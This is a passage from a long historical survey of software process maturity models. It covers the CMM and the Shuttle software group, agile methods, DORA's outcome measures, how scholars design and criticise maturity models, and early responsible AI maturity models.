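Flight software caused neither the Challenger nor the Columbia accident, which together killed fourteen people. Challenger broke apart because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003 because insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Challenger accident could not be evidence against a maturity rating in any case, because Humphrey published the five levels more than a year later. By the time of the Columbia accident, the software group had held its Level 5 rating for at least two years.

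NASA's later estimates, which Orr cites, show that the rating covered little of the danger. On the first flight, the estimated risk of losing the crew and vehicle was 1 in 12, and the risk of losing them to a software error during ascent was 1 in 600. For STS-133, one of the last flights, the figures were 1 in 90 and 1 in 4,400. Software errors during ascent therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the risk on both flights. Software's total share was somewhat higher because it could also fail at other times, but most of the risk clearly came from other causes.

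A rating covers only the practices that appraisers looked for in the part of the organization they examined. Harm can also come from causes outside that scope, including ones that other groups are responsible for. Even if the software group's rating was accurate in every detail, it would have been a mistake to take it as evidence that the Shuttle was safe to fly.

Some risks also arise between one group's work and another's. In 1984, engineers noticed that the software might send the commands that released the booster rockets with slightly wrong timing. They expected the equipment that received the commands to cope, but a test they requested showed that it did not. Hours before the planned launch, NASA stopped preparations until the software was fixed. An appraisal of the software group would show whether it controlled its own changes, but not how another team's hardware would respond to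 them.

Even within the group, a CMM rating left out some problems, because the model did not cover how to keep skilled people. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, reports problems with morale and an unstable workforce, worst between 1993 and 1998, when the aerospace industry was consolidating.

Outside reviewers can set a wider scope, but their reviews have limits too. In 1991 NASA commissioned the National Research Council to examine the flight software process, from requirements to the loading of code. United Space Alliance later set out to bring all its software groups up to CMMI standards, according to SpaceRef's *United Space Alliance Flight Software Element Achieves Industry’s Highest Rating*. Neither effort covered booster seals or the foam on the fuel tank.

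## 1998–2026: Agile development and exploratory research

The Shuttle programmers had one customer, which gave them written requirements. In the late 1990s, many companies writing software for the web could learn what their customers wanted only by releasing something and watching how people used it. Agile development suits this kind of work. A small team builds a working piece of the product in a few weeks, shows it to customers, and uses their reactions to choose what to build next. The team plans only the next few weeks in detail because it expects the rest to change.

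The best known agile methods are Scrum, which Jeff Sutherland and Ken Schwaber created in the 1990s, and Extreme Programming (XP), which is usually credited to Kent Beck, Ron Jeffries and Ward Cunningham. In 2001 the creators of several such methods wrote the Agile Manifesto. They saw value in plans and documentation but valued working software and responding to change more.

This looked like a direct attack on the CMM, since an appraiser looks for a documented plan and for evidence that managers act when a project departs from it. The SEI (2008) noted in a presentation on the dispute that executives usually ordered CMM programmes, while agile methods often began as a grass-roots effort. It added that supporters of the two approaches were "apt to demonize or ignore each other".

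### Extreme Programming and the 18 key process areas

Mark Paulk, who had led the work on version 1.1 of the CMM, thought the quarrel was mostly unnecessary. In *Extreme Programming from a CMM Perspective* (2001), he judged how well XP covers each of the key process areas.

Extreme Programming (XP) is meant for teams of fewer than ten people who share a room and face vague or fast-changing requirements. The customer writes short descriptions of features, called stories, and picks the ones to build next, and the team releases a new version about every two weeks. A real user sits with the programmers to answer questions. The programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it, and they work in pairs at one machine. Anyone may change any part of the code, and the team combines and retests everything many times a day.

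| Level | Largely covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Requirements management; project planning; project tracking and oversight | Quality assurance; configuration management | Subcontract management |
| 3 | Software product engineering; intergroup coordination; peer reviews | Organization process focus; organization process definition | Training program; integrated software management |
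| 4 | None | None | Quantitative process management; software quality management |
| 5 | None | Defect prevention | Technology change management; process change management |

XP does well on planning because the programmers estimate each story themselves, and Paulk says that estimates for two weeks of work are typically quite accurate. He quotes Humphrey's advice, "If you can't plan well, plan often." If the hospital billing team had worked this way, it would have had something to deliver on 1 May, though perhaps not everything it had promised. An agile team can meet nearly every deadline by changing what goes into a release, so meeting deadlines is weaker evidence of a good process for an agile team than for a team with a fixed list of features.

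Pair programming largely covers peer reviews, because a second person reads each line as the first writes it. Paulk cites research in which pairs who worked well together needed as little as 15 per cent more effort but finished 40 to 50 per cent sooner. If a job takes one programmer 100 hours, a pair working 115 hours between them finishes it in 57.5 hours, or 42.5 per cent sooner.

Quality assurance is the more worrying gap. In XP, colleagues keep each other to the team's standards, which Paulk thinks can work extremely well in a small team. But he points out that peer pressure may fail "when the entire team is being pushed", and that managers may never hear about the lapse. The hospital team dropped half its testing under this kind of pressure. Paulk wanted the wider organization to deal with the problem, since everyone on the team faces the same deadline.

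Under the minimum rule, a team that follows XP exactly as published stays at Level 1, because it only partly covers two of the Level 2 areas. Paulk says that a naive version of XP would not satisfy any key process area. XP barely addresses the company policies and senior management reviews that each area includes. In *xp and cmm*, Jeffries responded to a suggestion that XP was roughly a Level 1 process by describing it as a "vertical" slice through Levels 2 to 5. However, he would not call an XP team a Level 5 team, because the CMM requires much more documentation and proof.

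Paulk's table is one expert's judgment of XP as described on paper, and he had a professional interest in showing that the CMM was broad enough to include it. *Achieving CMMI Level 2 with Enhanced Extreme Programming Approach* (Kähkönen and Abrahamsson, 2004) gives his judgment some support. It describes a real project that assessors compared with CMMI. The project showed that an approach based on XP can reach Level 2, but that XP as its creators defined it is not enough.

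Paulk thought organizations should probably not use XP as published for life-critical systems. XP relies on changes taking little effort, so programmers constantly restructure code that already works. If engineers have proved mathematically that a control system will always respond in time, they have to redo the proof after any such restructuring.

### Scrum at a Level 5 company

Appraisers rated Systematic, a Danish software company with 371 employees, at CMMI Level 5, the highest level, in November 2005, before it turned to agile methods. Sutherland, Jakobsen and Johnson (2014) describe what happened next in *Scrum and CMMI Level 5*, a paper they first presented in 2007.

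A Scrum team keeps a ranked list of everything it might build. In each sprint, a period of at most a month, the team finishes the top items and then reviews the result and how it worked as a team. Systematic kept its CMMI procedures for estimating the whole project and managing its risks, but stopped analysing every feature in detail at the start. It estimated items near the top of the list carefully and the rest roughly.

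The paper compares the total effort needed for the same project. A Level 1 company uses 100 units, half of them on rework. Systematic at Level 5 used 69, with 50 for the work itself, 10 for rework and 9 for running the process. With Scrum, the total fell to 35, with 25 for work, 6 for rework and 4 for process.

At Systematic, two small pilot projects that used Scrum were no more productive than the company's earlier small projects. Productivity doubled only on large projects, which Systematic defined as those above 4,000 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. Those projects had made other improvements at the same time, and Sutherland and colleagues accept that Scrum did not cause the whole gain. They also call the gain a "201% increase", which would mean that productivity tripled. Since they write elsewhere that it doubled, they probably mean 201 per cent of the old figure.

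Systematic measured productivity in lines of code per hour. This measure can rise when programmers write more tests, and it misses some real savings. One customer asked for a fixed set of requirements that Systematic thought exceeded the customer's needs. After Systematic shared its internal estimates, the customer cut both the requirements and the price by half. This saving was probably the paper's most valuable result for customers, but it would not have changed the number of lines per hour.

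The testing results are more convincing because they have an obvious mechanism. One project split features that would take hundreds of hours into stories of 20 to 40 hours. Developers had to decide how to test a story before writing any code, and an inspector checked their work at a few points, usually in under five minutes. Coding defects in the final test fell by 38 per cent compared with earlier processes. Another project seated test specialists with the developers, and its defects fell by 42 per cent. But Sutherland and colleagues also report that Systematic had cut rework by 38 to 42 per cent by reaching Level 5, before it adopted Scrum. The match may be a coincidence, or they may have credited the same savings to two causes.

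According to Scrum Inc., Sutherland's company, the paper was written by a co-creator of Scrum, the leader of Systematic's process group and a CMMI auditor. All three had reason to want the combination to work, and Sutherland had trained Systematic's staff. Jakobsen and Sutherland (2014) report in *Scrum and CMMI* that Systematic went on to use Scrum on all its projects, and they repeat the claims of doubled productivity and 40 per cent fewer defects. This suggests that the company was satisfied, but it does not independently confirm the claims.

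Sutherland and colleagues also thought agile companies could learn from CMMI. In their view, the largest weakness of most agile methods is that they offer little help in spreading good practice through a whole company. CMMI has *generic practices* for this purpose, which apply to every process area. For example, somebody who does not manage the project checks whether the team follows its method, and the company keeps one description of the method so that people can move between teams.

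In 2008 the SEI made the same case in *CMMI or Agile: Why Not Embrace Both!*, which agile practitioners and SEI staff wrote together. In *Agile CMMI*, a reviewer for the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's called its five writers "likely the bravest group of people in the IT industry". The paper traced much of the hostility between the two movements to their origins. The CMM's early users ran large government projects where failure had serious consequences, while agile methods came from small teams with shifting requirements, and each side judged the other by its extremes.

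### Why small companies decline

Most agile teams were small, and small companies had difficulty with the CMM. Paulk's 1998 paper *Using the Software CMM in Small Organizations* reports that a workshop on adapting the model had to give up on a version for small organizations because the participants could not agree on what "small" meant. He argues that size should change how people carry out a practice but not its purpose. A team of five still needs to control changes, but it does not need a committee to approve them. A process description may fit on one or two pages, but it needs more detail than "Go ask George", which was the whole of one estimating procedure he mentions.

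*An exploratory study of why organizations do not adopt CMMI* (Staples, Niazi and colleagues, 2007) analysed two months of sales records from an Australian company that sold CMMI services. The most common reasons organizations gave for refusing were that they were small, the services cost too much, they had no time, and they were already using another method. Small organizations tended to say that adopting CMMI was not feasible, rather than that it would bring no benefit. However, they were talking to a salesperson, and some may have said they were too small because it was more polite than saying they doubted CMMI would work.

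Malaysian companies were more openly doubtful. In *Overcoming the First Hurdle*, Khurshid, Bannerman and Staples looked at three consultancies' attempts to sell a government-subsidized Level 2 programme. Companies most often said that it was too expensive, even with the subsidy, or that they were unsure of the benefits. *Ignoring "Best Practice"*, a study of small Irish software firms, also found that cost was the main obstacle.

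Their reluctance makes sense given the size of the gains. Clark estimated that moving up a level cuts effort by 4 to 11 per cent. For the hospital team of fifteen, that would save 0.6 to 1.65 person-years a year. One full-time process specialist would use up one person-year, so the team might gain a little time or lose some. A company with 1,000 developers would save 40 to 110 person-years a year, and the process group Humphrey recommended would use 10 to 20. The saving grows with the number of developers, but much of the work of writing procedures and preparing for an appraisal stays the same.

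*Systematic review of organizational motivations for adopting CMM-based SPI*, by Staples and Niazi, covers more than forty studies of organizations that had adopted the model and finds that their stated reasons usually concerned the quality of their products and projects. Sutherland and colleagues are more open about a commercial reason, writing that customers increasingly require Level 5 and that it is key to winning large contracts, especially in defence and healthcare. A small company that does not bid for such contracts does not get that benefit either.

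### Research and the limits of repetition

In an agile project the customer may not know what they want until they see it, while in research nobody knows whether what they are looking for exists. Paulk listed research organizations and rapid prototyping among the settings where people have to interpret the CMM with care. He also wrote that software processes should be "repeatable, even if they are not repetitive", which helps separate the practices that suit research from those that don't. He gave no data on research laboratories, so the division below is based on what each practice assumes.

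Some of the CMM's practices help make exploratory research repeatable. A group of scientists using computer simulations to find out whether an ocean current is weakening will never run the same study twice, but another group should be able to repeat it. Configuration management records which version of the code and which data produced a published graph. Peer review can catch an error in the code that happens to give the expected answer. Records of every experiment, including the failed ones, keep a new member of the group from spending months on an idea that a former colleague had already ruled out. Planning is also useful if the group commits only to the next experiment and decides afterwards whether to continue.

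Statistical control is harder to carry over to research because it depends on repeating roughly the same work. The scientists change their method after every result, so an average over their last twenty experiments does not describe any process they will use again. A Level 4 company would look for the special cause of an unusual result and remove it, but in research that result may be the discovery. Staff who learn to bring unusual results back within the expected range would therefore be a liability in a laboratory.

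Comparing results with the plan is a poor test for similar reasons. A group that always finishes on time with the result it predicted is probably choosing easy questions. Paulk conceded in 2001 that companies that value innovation more than operations might give less weight to consistency and predictability, though he thought performing well still mattered to them.

Even so, much laboratory work is repetitive. The ocean scientists load new measurements every week and run thousands of simulations on the same machines. If 2 per cent of runs normally crash and 9 per cent crash this week, something has probably broken, and a control chart is a good way to notice the change.

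### Outcomes instead of levels

A more recent attack on maturity models came from researchers who liked measurement as much as Humphrey did. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim published *Accelerate* in 2018, drawing on four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses. The surveys belonged to a research programme called DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which Google acquired the same year. They measured how well a team delivers software in four ways:

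- how often it releases changes
- how long a finished change takes to reach users
- what share of changes cause a failure
- how quickly the team restores service after one

Forsgren, Humble and Kim object that maturity models treat improvement as something an organization can finish. They also say that these models prescribe much the same steps for every organization, score skills and tools without tying them to results, and use fixed levels that go out of date as technology changes. They prefer to identify which capabilities, such as automated testing, are associated with better results, and let each team work on whatever holds it back. In their data, teams that released more often also had fewer failures, contrary to the common belief that speed comes at the expense of stability.

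The objection that a maturity model lets companies declare themselves finished is unfair to the text of the CMM, because Level 5 consists of continual improvement. The continuous form of CMMI also lets a company choose which process areas to improve. Mark Paulk, the CMM's editor, had made a similar point about ratings twenty years earlier. He wrote in 1998 that levels "should be measures of improvement, not goals of improvement" and called it an abuse to tick off practices one by one. But he also admitted that he had no solution for companies that chase a level without fixing the underlying work, and many companies did use the CMM in the way the objection describes.

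The objection about results is harder to answer, since most of the evidence for maturity levels came from volunteers and single companies. DORA's evidence has weaknesses too. Respondents choose to take part, and the same person usually reports both the team's practices and its performance, as in Goldenson and Herbsleb's survey of appraised organizations. For years DORA also sorted teams into levels of its own (low, medium, high and elite performers), though it based them on results. In 2025 it replaced them with seven team profiles.

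Outcome measures also need many outcomes to be useful. If a team releases 200 changes a month and 5 per cent of them fail, it sees about ten failures and will soon notice if the rate triples. A team that updates an infusion pump four times a year would expect one failure in five years at 5 per cent and three at 15 per cent. It could not detect the increase in time to act, and each failure might hurt a patient. That team's only early evidence, however imperfect, comes from examining its process. DORA's approach works better for a website, because releases are frequent and failures usually do little harm and give quick information.

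DORA has since applied its method to AI-assisted programming. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25 per cent increase in a team's use of AI was associated with 1.5 per cent less delivery throughput and 7.2 per cent less stability. In the 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. DORA concluded that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses an organization already has. The survey results are only associations, so better-run teams may have got more out of the same tools. The seven capabilities DORA recommends for getting more out of AI include strong version control, already a Level 2 requirement in 1993, and small batches of work, the core of XP.

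### Companies that train models

At a company that trains AI models, the CMM's assumptions suit the work of engineers, who release products, run evaluations and keep large computing clusters working, but not the work of researchers, who try ideas that mostly fail.

The CMM's argument about noise also applies to the research. Small models that differ only in their random starting point get slightly different test scores. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, reliably detecting a 0.4-point improvement from a new data mixture takes 16 × 0.5² / 0.4², or 25, training runs with each of the old and new mixtures, by the formula used earlier for defects. This is practical for small models but not for the largest, which a company may train only once. The company therefore has to predict the result of the big run from the small ones, and, as with the CMM's unprecedented systems, it has no stable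 baseline for a model larger than any it has built.

Evaluations before release are different because a company repeats them for each model. It can write down the procedure, keep the records and check whether staff followed it, even when the model itself is new. Paulk's two reservations about XP apply well here. Engineers who restructure a control system have to repeat their proof, and a company that trains a model further after testing it has to ask which of its test results still hold. Being able to make changes easily is an advantage only if rechecking them is also easy. Colleagues are also a weak safeguard when they are all under pressure to meet a release date, so somebody outside the team needs to be able to see that it skipped a test.

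A single maturity level would poorly describe a company that does both exploratory research and evaluations. Under the minimum rule, loose planning in the research groups could hold the company at Level 1 even if its evaluations were excellent. If the appraisal covered only the evaluation team, the company could advertise a high rating that left out the research where its new risks begin. Separate ratings for each process, as in the continuous form of CMMI, would at least show readers which parts of the work had been examined.

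## 1984–2026: How scholars design maturity models and what they criticize

Even when an appraisal rates each process separately, the levels within each process come in a fixed order. Information systems scholars, who study how organizations use computers, were arguing about such sequences before the CMM existed. The management scholar Richard Nolan proposed the best-known one in 1973.

### Nolan's stages of computing growth

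Nolan plotted three firms' spending on computing and saw it follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. He treated the curve's three turning points as boundaries between four stages. In *initiation*, a firm uses a computer for a few basic tasks and plans little. In *contagion*, managers encourage its use and costs rise sharply. A cost crisis leads to *control*, when managers centralize computing, set standards and charge departments for what they use. In *integration*, they refine these controls until computing can grow without runaway costs.

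King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, trace how Nolan's stage model changed. Nolan first offered it as a hypothesis and thought that no organization had yet reached its fourth stage, integration. Within a year he and a co-author were presenting it as a tool for managers, and by 1979 he was calling it "a generic and empirically supported theory". He had predicted that spending would level off in the fourth stage. When it kept growing, he attributed the growth to new technology and new knowledge, and added two stages, for a total of six, in which firms manage their data rather than their computers. King and Kraemer object that he rewrote the premises to fit a changed conclusion. Budget figures cannot refute the model if its designer can add a stage whenever a prediction fails.

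They also doubted that a firm's computing budget could stand in for its technology, business conditions and what its managers had learned. The S-shaped curve is weak evidence in any case. Datamation's *Stages of growth* notes in a caption that such a curve can depict the beginning, growth and maturity of "anything whatever".

Other researchers' tests did not support the model. Lucas and Sutton found that computing budgets in Californian local governments tended to grow in a straight line. Goldstein and McCririck studied 273 organizations and could not confirm Nolan's prediction that mature computing departments would manage data more formally. In King and Kraemer's own study of 56 cities in ten countries, the cities with the most "mature" policies had the most problems with computing. This does not show that the policies caused the problems, because cities with many problems have more reason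 to adopt strict policies.

In *A critique of the stage hypothesis*, published in the same issue of *Communications of the ACM*, Benbasat, Dexter and colleagues (1984) summarized seven empirical studies and concluded that the studies cast considerable doubt on the model. They noted that practitioners had widely accepted the model despite little formal evidence.

Some parts of Nolan's model held up better in tests than the model as a whole. Drury (1983), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth*, could not validate the stages using Nolan's full set of benchmarks, but found that individual benchmarks were related to particular management issues. Mahmood and Becker (1985), in *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, found a significant relationship between Nolan's maturity measures and user satisfaction, although each measure alone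 was a weak predictor. A list of practices can therefore be useful even if organizations do not adopt them in stages.

King and Kraemer's most lasting criticism of Nolan's model is that it is mostly *evolutionist*, meaning that it describes the direction of change and its final state, with some elements of a mechanism. They call a theory *evolutionary* if it describes the mechanism that produces each change. The theory that firms move from contagion to control is evolutionist. An evolutionary theory would explain why a particular firm, given its problems and the choices open to it, adopts one policy and keeps it. It would also allow for firms that go back and forth, as many do between centralizing and decentralizing.

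The CMM's designers did better by giving a reason for each step. For example, an improvement is hard to detect in an erratic process. But those reasons apply to software projects, so a designer who borrows the five levels for another field needs new ones.

### The spread of the CMM's design

Many designers borrowed the levels anyway. *Understanding the Main Phases of Developing a Maturity Assessment Model* (de Bruin, Freeze and colleagues, 2005) counted more than 150 maturity models, for subjects as different as innovation and IT services. *Maturity Models in IS Research* (Becker, Niehaves and colleagues, 2010) found more than 1,000 academic articles from 1994 to 2009 that probably dealt with maturity models, but only 20 in the main information systems journals. Of those 20, 15 built on the CMM family. Becker and colleagues could not tell what research method was used in six, most of which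 proposed new models.

Two groups of scholars responded with instructions for building a model. De Bruin and colleagues divided the process into six phases, drawing on their experience building one model for business process management and another for knowledge management. Becker, Knackstedt and Pöppelbuß published eight guidelines in 2009, which Mettler and Ballester reprint and extend in *Maturity Models in Information Systems* (2021).

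Suppose a trade association wants to grade how well companies handle AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system harms someone or nearly does. The six phases might go like this:

| Phase | What the designers settle | The incident-reporting model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The subject and the partners | Companies that use AI to serve customers; the association works with researchers and six member companies |
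| Design | The users, the assessors and the levels | Five levels; outside assessors; results for managers and insurers |
| Populate | The areas to assess and the questions | Detection, reporting, investigation, correction and shared lessons |
| Test | Whether the questions are clear, complete and reliable | Two assessors rate the same companies separately |
| Deploy | Who uses the model first, and who next | The six members, then companies that had no part in the design |
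| Maintain | How to keep records and revise the model | The association stores the results and updates the questions as AI systems change |

In the design phase, the association has to choose whether to define the levels or the measurements first. De Bruin and colleagues recommend starting with the levels in a young field, where there is little evidence of what maturity looks like, and with the measurements in a developed one. AI incident reporting is a young field, so the association defines the levels first, initially basing them on informed opinion.

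The association could populate the model using the Delphi technique, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires without meeting. De Bruin and her colleague Michael Rosemann did this for business process management because it gave them access to experts around the world and prevented dominant personalities from steering the group. The knowledge management team used focus groups because one large company was supplying the participants. The choice of method affects whose idea of maturity the model contains; a panel of safety managers, for example, might never mention the customers harmed by incidents.

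The test phase could expose a bad criterion. Suppose the draft awards Level 4 in reporting to any company whose reported incidents fell during the year, and one company in the pilot reaches Level 4 because its staff have stopped filing reports. The designers would then go back a phase and write a better criterion, under which assessors plant ten known faults in a test system and count how many the staff report.

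The guidelines of Becker, Knackstedt and Pöppelbuß would require the association to do more before it starts. It would have to compare its plan with existing models and show that the problem matters to researchers or practitioners. Airlines and hospitals have long run incident-reporting systems, so adapting one of their models might be enough. The designers would also have to document every step and evaluate the model's effectiveness repeatedly. Evaluation is the hardest requirement to meet, because the association would have to find out whether companies at higher levels have fewer repeat incidents. De Bruin and colleagues also want models to include the link with performance, but mainly at a later stage, once a model starts to recommend improvements.

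Mettler and Ballester think many designers fail earlier, because they never state what a higher level should improve. The association might want faster reports, more complete reports or fewer repeat incidents, and these goals can conflict if staff rush to meet a deadline. They also complain that designers treat everything as a process. Mettler and Ballester say one would probably judge how ripe an apple is by measuring its sugar, not by studying how it grew. In incident reporting, investigators' skills may matter as much as the procedure they follow.

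### Choosing what to improve

Pöppelbuß and Röglinger wrote principles for the finished model rather than for the work of designing it. In their view, every model should include a definition of maturity, an explanation of why one level follows another and an account of how far the model has been tested. A model for diagnosis also needs criteria that different assessors would apply in the same way. A model for giving advice needs a list of improvements and a method, which they call a decision calculus, for choosing among them according to the company's goals.

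Suppose that a company has $100,000 for improving how it handles AI incidents, and estimates the following:

| Improvement | Cost | Repeat incidents prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time investigator | $100,000 | 9 |
| Anonymous reporting channel | $40,000 | 6 |
| Public database of lessons | $60,000 | 2 |

The company should hire the investigator, who prevents nine repeat incidents a year, while the channel and the database together prevent eight. Suppose a large customer insists on a maturity level that requires the channel and the database. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger would treat this as an extra restriction on the choice. The company would then buy the channel and the database and have one more repeat incident a year. A good decision method shows this effect of meeting the customer's requirement, which a plain list of missing practices would leave out.

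Pöppelbuß and Röglinger checked three well-known business process management models and found little help with this choice, as did the later review of ten such models. One of the designers, Michael Hammer, did tell companies to start with the areas they had marked red. That is simple to apply, but in the example above it could lead the company to build the database first.

These methods have had limited influence. Felch (2023), in *Do Procedure Models Actually Guide Maturity Model Design?*, examined 517 articles that cite at least one of five published design methods. Only 109 (21 per cent) used a method to develop a model. The rest cited the methods for other reasons, such as their account of what maturity models are for. Felch also looked at 24 models of digitalization and automated manufacturing and found that designers reported using one of the methods for only five.

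Some of the other 19 came from companies such as PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had little reason to cite academic papers, and designers can follow sensible steps without citing anyone. Mettler and Ballester found a problem more serious than missing citations: authors often cite guidelines to make their research look rigorous without reporting how they followed each one. Even a well-documented design process shows only that the designers worked carefully, not that higher levels go with better results.

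### Building levels from data

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests, lets data determine the order of the practices. It treats each practice as an exam question and each company as a candidate. The probability that a company has a practice is:

P = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here θ is the company's maturity and b is the difficulty of the practice. When the two are equal, the probability is one half, and each additional point of maturity multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the company's maturity is 0.5, the formula gives these results for three practices:

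| Practice | Difficulty (b) | θ − b | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have a way to report AI incidents | −1.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Someone investigates every report | 0.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| The company publishes the lessons | 2.0 | −1.5 | 18% |

In practice, the association would have to estimate these numbers. It would ask perhaps 200 companies which practices they have, and a computer would find the values of θ and b that best fit the answers. The designers would then group practices of similar difficulty into levels. Unlike the CMM's levels, the scale also shows how far apart practices are in difficulty. In this example, the step from reporting to investigating is 1.5 points and the step from investigating to publishing is 2.

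These distances measure how hard a practice is to adopt, or just how rare it is, not how much good it does. If only three companies in the country hold an annual banquet for incident reporters, the calculation will put the banquet at the top of the scale whether or not it improves reporting.

The method also assumes that maturity is a single quality. Jung and Goldenson found at least three in their analysis of CMM appraisals, which suggests that this assumption will often be false. The estimate of a company's maturity depends only on how many of the practices it has. A company with only the first two practices in the table gets the same estimate as a company with only the last two, where staff have no way to report incidents. Under the formula, the first combination is about 33 times as likely as the second, so analysts can at least flag the second as unusual.

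In 1997, Dekleva and Drehmer applied the Rasch model to software engineering practices. Their article was one of only four on maturity models that Becker and colleagues found in the field's eight leading journals.

### Several routes to the same result

A single scale does not account for companies that succeed in different ways. Teo and King argued in 1997 that several paths to maturity may be equally good, and Mettler and Ballester add that a small firm may need a different path from a large one.

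Set-theoretic methods look for such paths. The best known is qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, and Lasrado and colleagues published guidelines in 2016 for using the set-theoretic approach on maturity models. The researcher groups companies by the combination of practices they have and calculates what share of each group gets the desired result. In an invented survey of 20 companies, the desired result is that few incidents happen twice:

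| Practices in place | Companies | With few repeats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reporting and investigators | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Automatic monitoring and investigators | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Staff reporting and automatic monitoring | 6 | 1 | 17% |

Researchers commonly require a share of about 80 per cent before they call a combination sufficient. Two combinations qualify here, and both include investigators. A company can learn of its incidents from staff or from software, as long as somebody follows them up. A maturity model that required staff reporting at Level 2 would keep the second group at Level 1, even though those companies seem not to need staff reporting.

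With so few companies, one case can change the result. If one more company in the second group had had repeat incidents, the group's share would fall to 67 per cent and the second route would disappear. The table also shows the companies at only one moment, so it does not show the order in which they adopted their practices, which is what a maturity model is supposed to advise on. A researcher would have to follow the same companies for years to learn that order.

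### Four strong areas and one weak one

Whichever way designers build the levels, they still have to decide how to combine the scores from different areas. Suppose assessors score two companies on the five areas of the incident-reporting model:

| Company | Detection | Reporting | Investigation | Correction | Shared lessons | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 1 |
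| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Company A is ahead under the averaging rule and two levels behind under the minimum rule, which the CMM used. The minimum rule seems more accurate here, because if staff do not report what they see, A's investigators never hear about many incidents and their skill is wasted. But if A's weak area were shared lessons, it could still find and fix its own problems, and a rating of 1 would be far too harsh. The right rule depends on whether weakness in one area undermines the others or each area contributes separately to the same goal.

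Weights do not solve the problem. If A's weak area, reporting, has a share w of the total weight, A's score is 4 − 3w, so A still scores 2.5 even if reporting counts for half the total. Weights also determine how much a gain in one area offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a one-level gain in shared lessons offsets a one-level loss in detection, and a designer ought to justify that trade.

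The two rules also reward different behaviour. Under the averaging rule, A can raise its score by 0.2 by improving any area by one level, so it will probably pick the cheapest one to improve. Under the minimum rule, A's score won't rise until it improves its reporting.

The minimum rule is more sensitive to mistakes, however. Suppose a company deserves a 4 in all five areas, and assessors score each area one level too low 10 per cent of the time. The average will typically be about 3.9. But the chance that all five scores are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the minimum rule will underrate the company 41 per cent of the time. With 18 areas, the number in the CMM, it will do so 85 per cent of the time.

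De Bruin and colleagues recommend layered models for complicated subjects, with an overall result for executives and separate scores for the people responsible for improvements. Another compromise is to average the scores but cap the overall result while any critical area is at Level 1. This works only if the designers can defend their choice of critical areas, so they need a theory of how incidents turn into harm. Groups that score AI companies face the same choice.

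### Usefulness as a defence

Mettler and Ballester write that the list of flaws in maturity models "seems to be endless". Because the models are in demand, they still advise scholars not to abandon them. The National Health Service in England and the Pan American Health Organization, for example, use digital maturity self-assessments to see how far the organizations in their health systems are meeting their goals. Mettler and Ballester argue that if information systems scholars left the subject to engineers and computer scientists, it would lose those scholars' understanding of how people and technology work together.

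Some defenders go further and argue that people should judge a maturity model as a tool, by its usefulness and not by whether organizations really evolve in stages. This answers part of King and Kraemer's criticism, because a manager can use a checklist of sensible practices without believing that every company passes through a contagion stage. But the defence raises the standard of evidence in another way, since companies that use a useful tool should end up better off than similar companies that don't.

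Evidence of that kind is scarce. Mettler and Ballester reviewed 129 articles from 1992 to 2018 and found that 123 proposed a new model or evaluated an existing one. They do not report how many followed companies long enough to see results, and they call for long-term studies of what the models achieve in practice. Roy Wendler's 2012 review also found that researchers developed many more models than they validated. Among the 20 articles that Becker and colleagues examined in detail, every one that tested or questioned the theory of maturity models dealt with the CMM family. The studies of Motorola's projects and of inventory software are evidence about software processes, so they do not show whether the five levels would work in another field.

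More recent work has focused on the quality of the models themselves. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models*, published by PeerJ, warns that the value of many new models is questionable until someone assesses them. The framework, which experts reviewed, proposes criteria under four headings: basic information, structure, assessment methods and support for implementation. An organization could use these criteria to reject a vague or badly documented model before paying for an appraisal. But a model could meet all the criteria and still have levels that do not predict results.

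## 2019–2026: Responsible AI maturity models from companies and consultancies

Responsible AI (RAI) covers the practices organizations use to try to make AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. Most technology companies began actively working on it in 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). Many adopted principles as a form of self-regulation but struggled to put them into practice. Maturity models offered a way to measure their progress.

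CSIRO's *RAI Maturity Model*, a page from Australia's national science agency, lists several early maturity models. Element AI's model graded how far a company had adopted AI of any kind, in five levels from exploring to transforming. A company at the top level uses AI widely, so it has more opportunities to cause harm. The model from Salesforce, which sells customer management software, graded safeguards instead. Its four stages are ad hoc, organized and repeatable, managed and sustainable, and optimized and innovative. Humphrey's 1987 framework also had levels named "repeatable", "managed" and "optimized".

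Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also used four stages. In 2021 it surveyed senior executives at more than 1,000 large organizations and placed 14 per cent in the lagging stage, 34 per cent in developing, 31 per cent in advanced and 21 per cent in leading, according to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*. Fewer than half of those that reported using AI at scale had a fully mature responsible AI programme. The claim that many organizations overestimate their maturity is plausible, but it also suits a consultancy seeking clients. Executives seem to have supplied both the high opinions of their companies and the survey answers that BCG graded, so BCG was comparing one kind of self-report with another.

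### Microsoft's 24 dimensions

*Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, is the most detailed of the company models. The team found that existing AI maturity models, including IBM's and Oracle's, covered responsible AI too little. They followed the design guidelines of Becker, de Bruin and others, and began with 47 interviews. They asked responsible AI specialists and people who build AI products to describe practices they had seen and say which seemed more or less mature. Then 56 Microsoft experts revised the draft in 23 focus groups and 17 further interviews. About 90 people took part, so some must have been involved in both stages.

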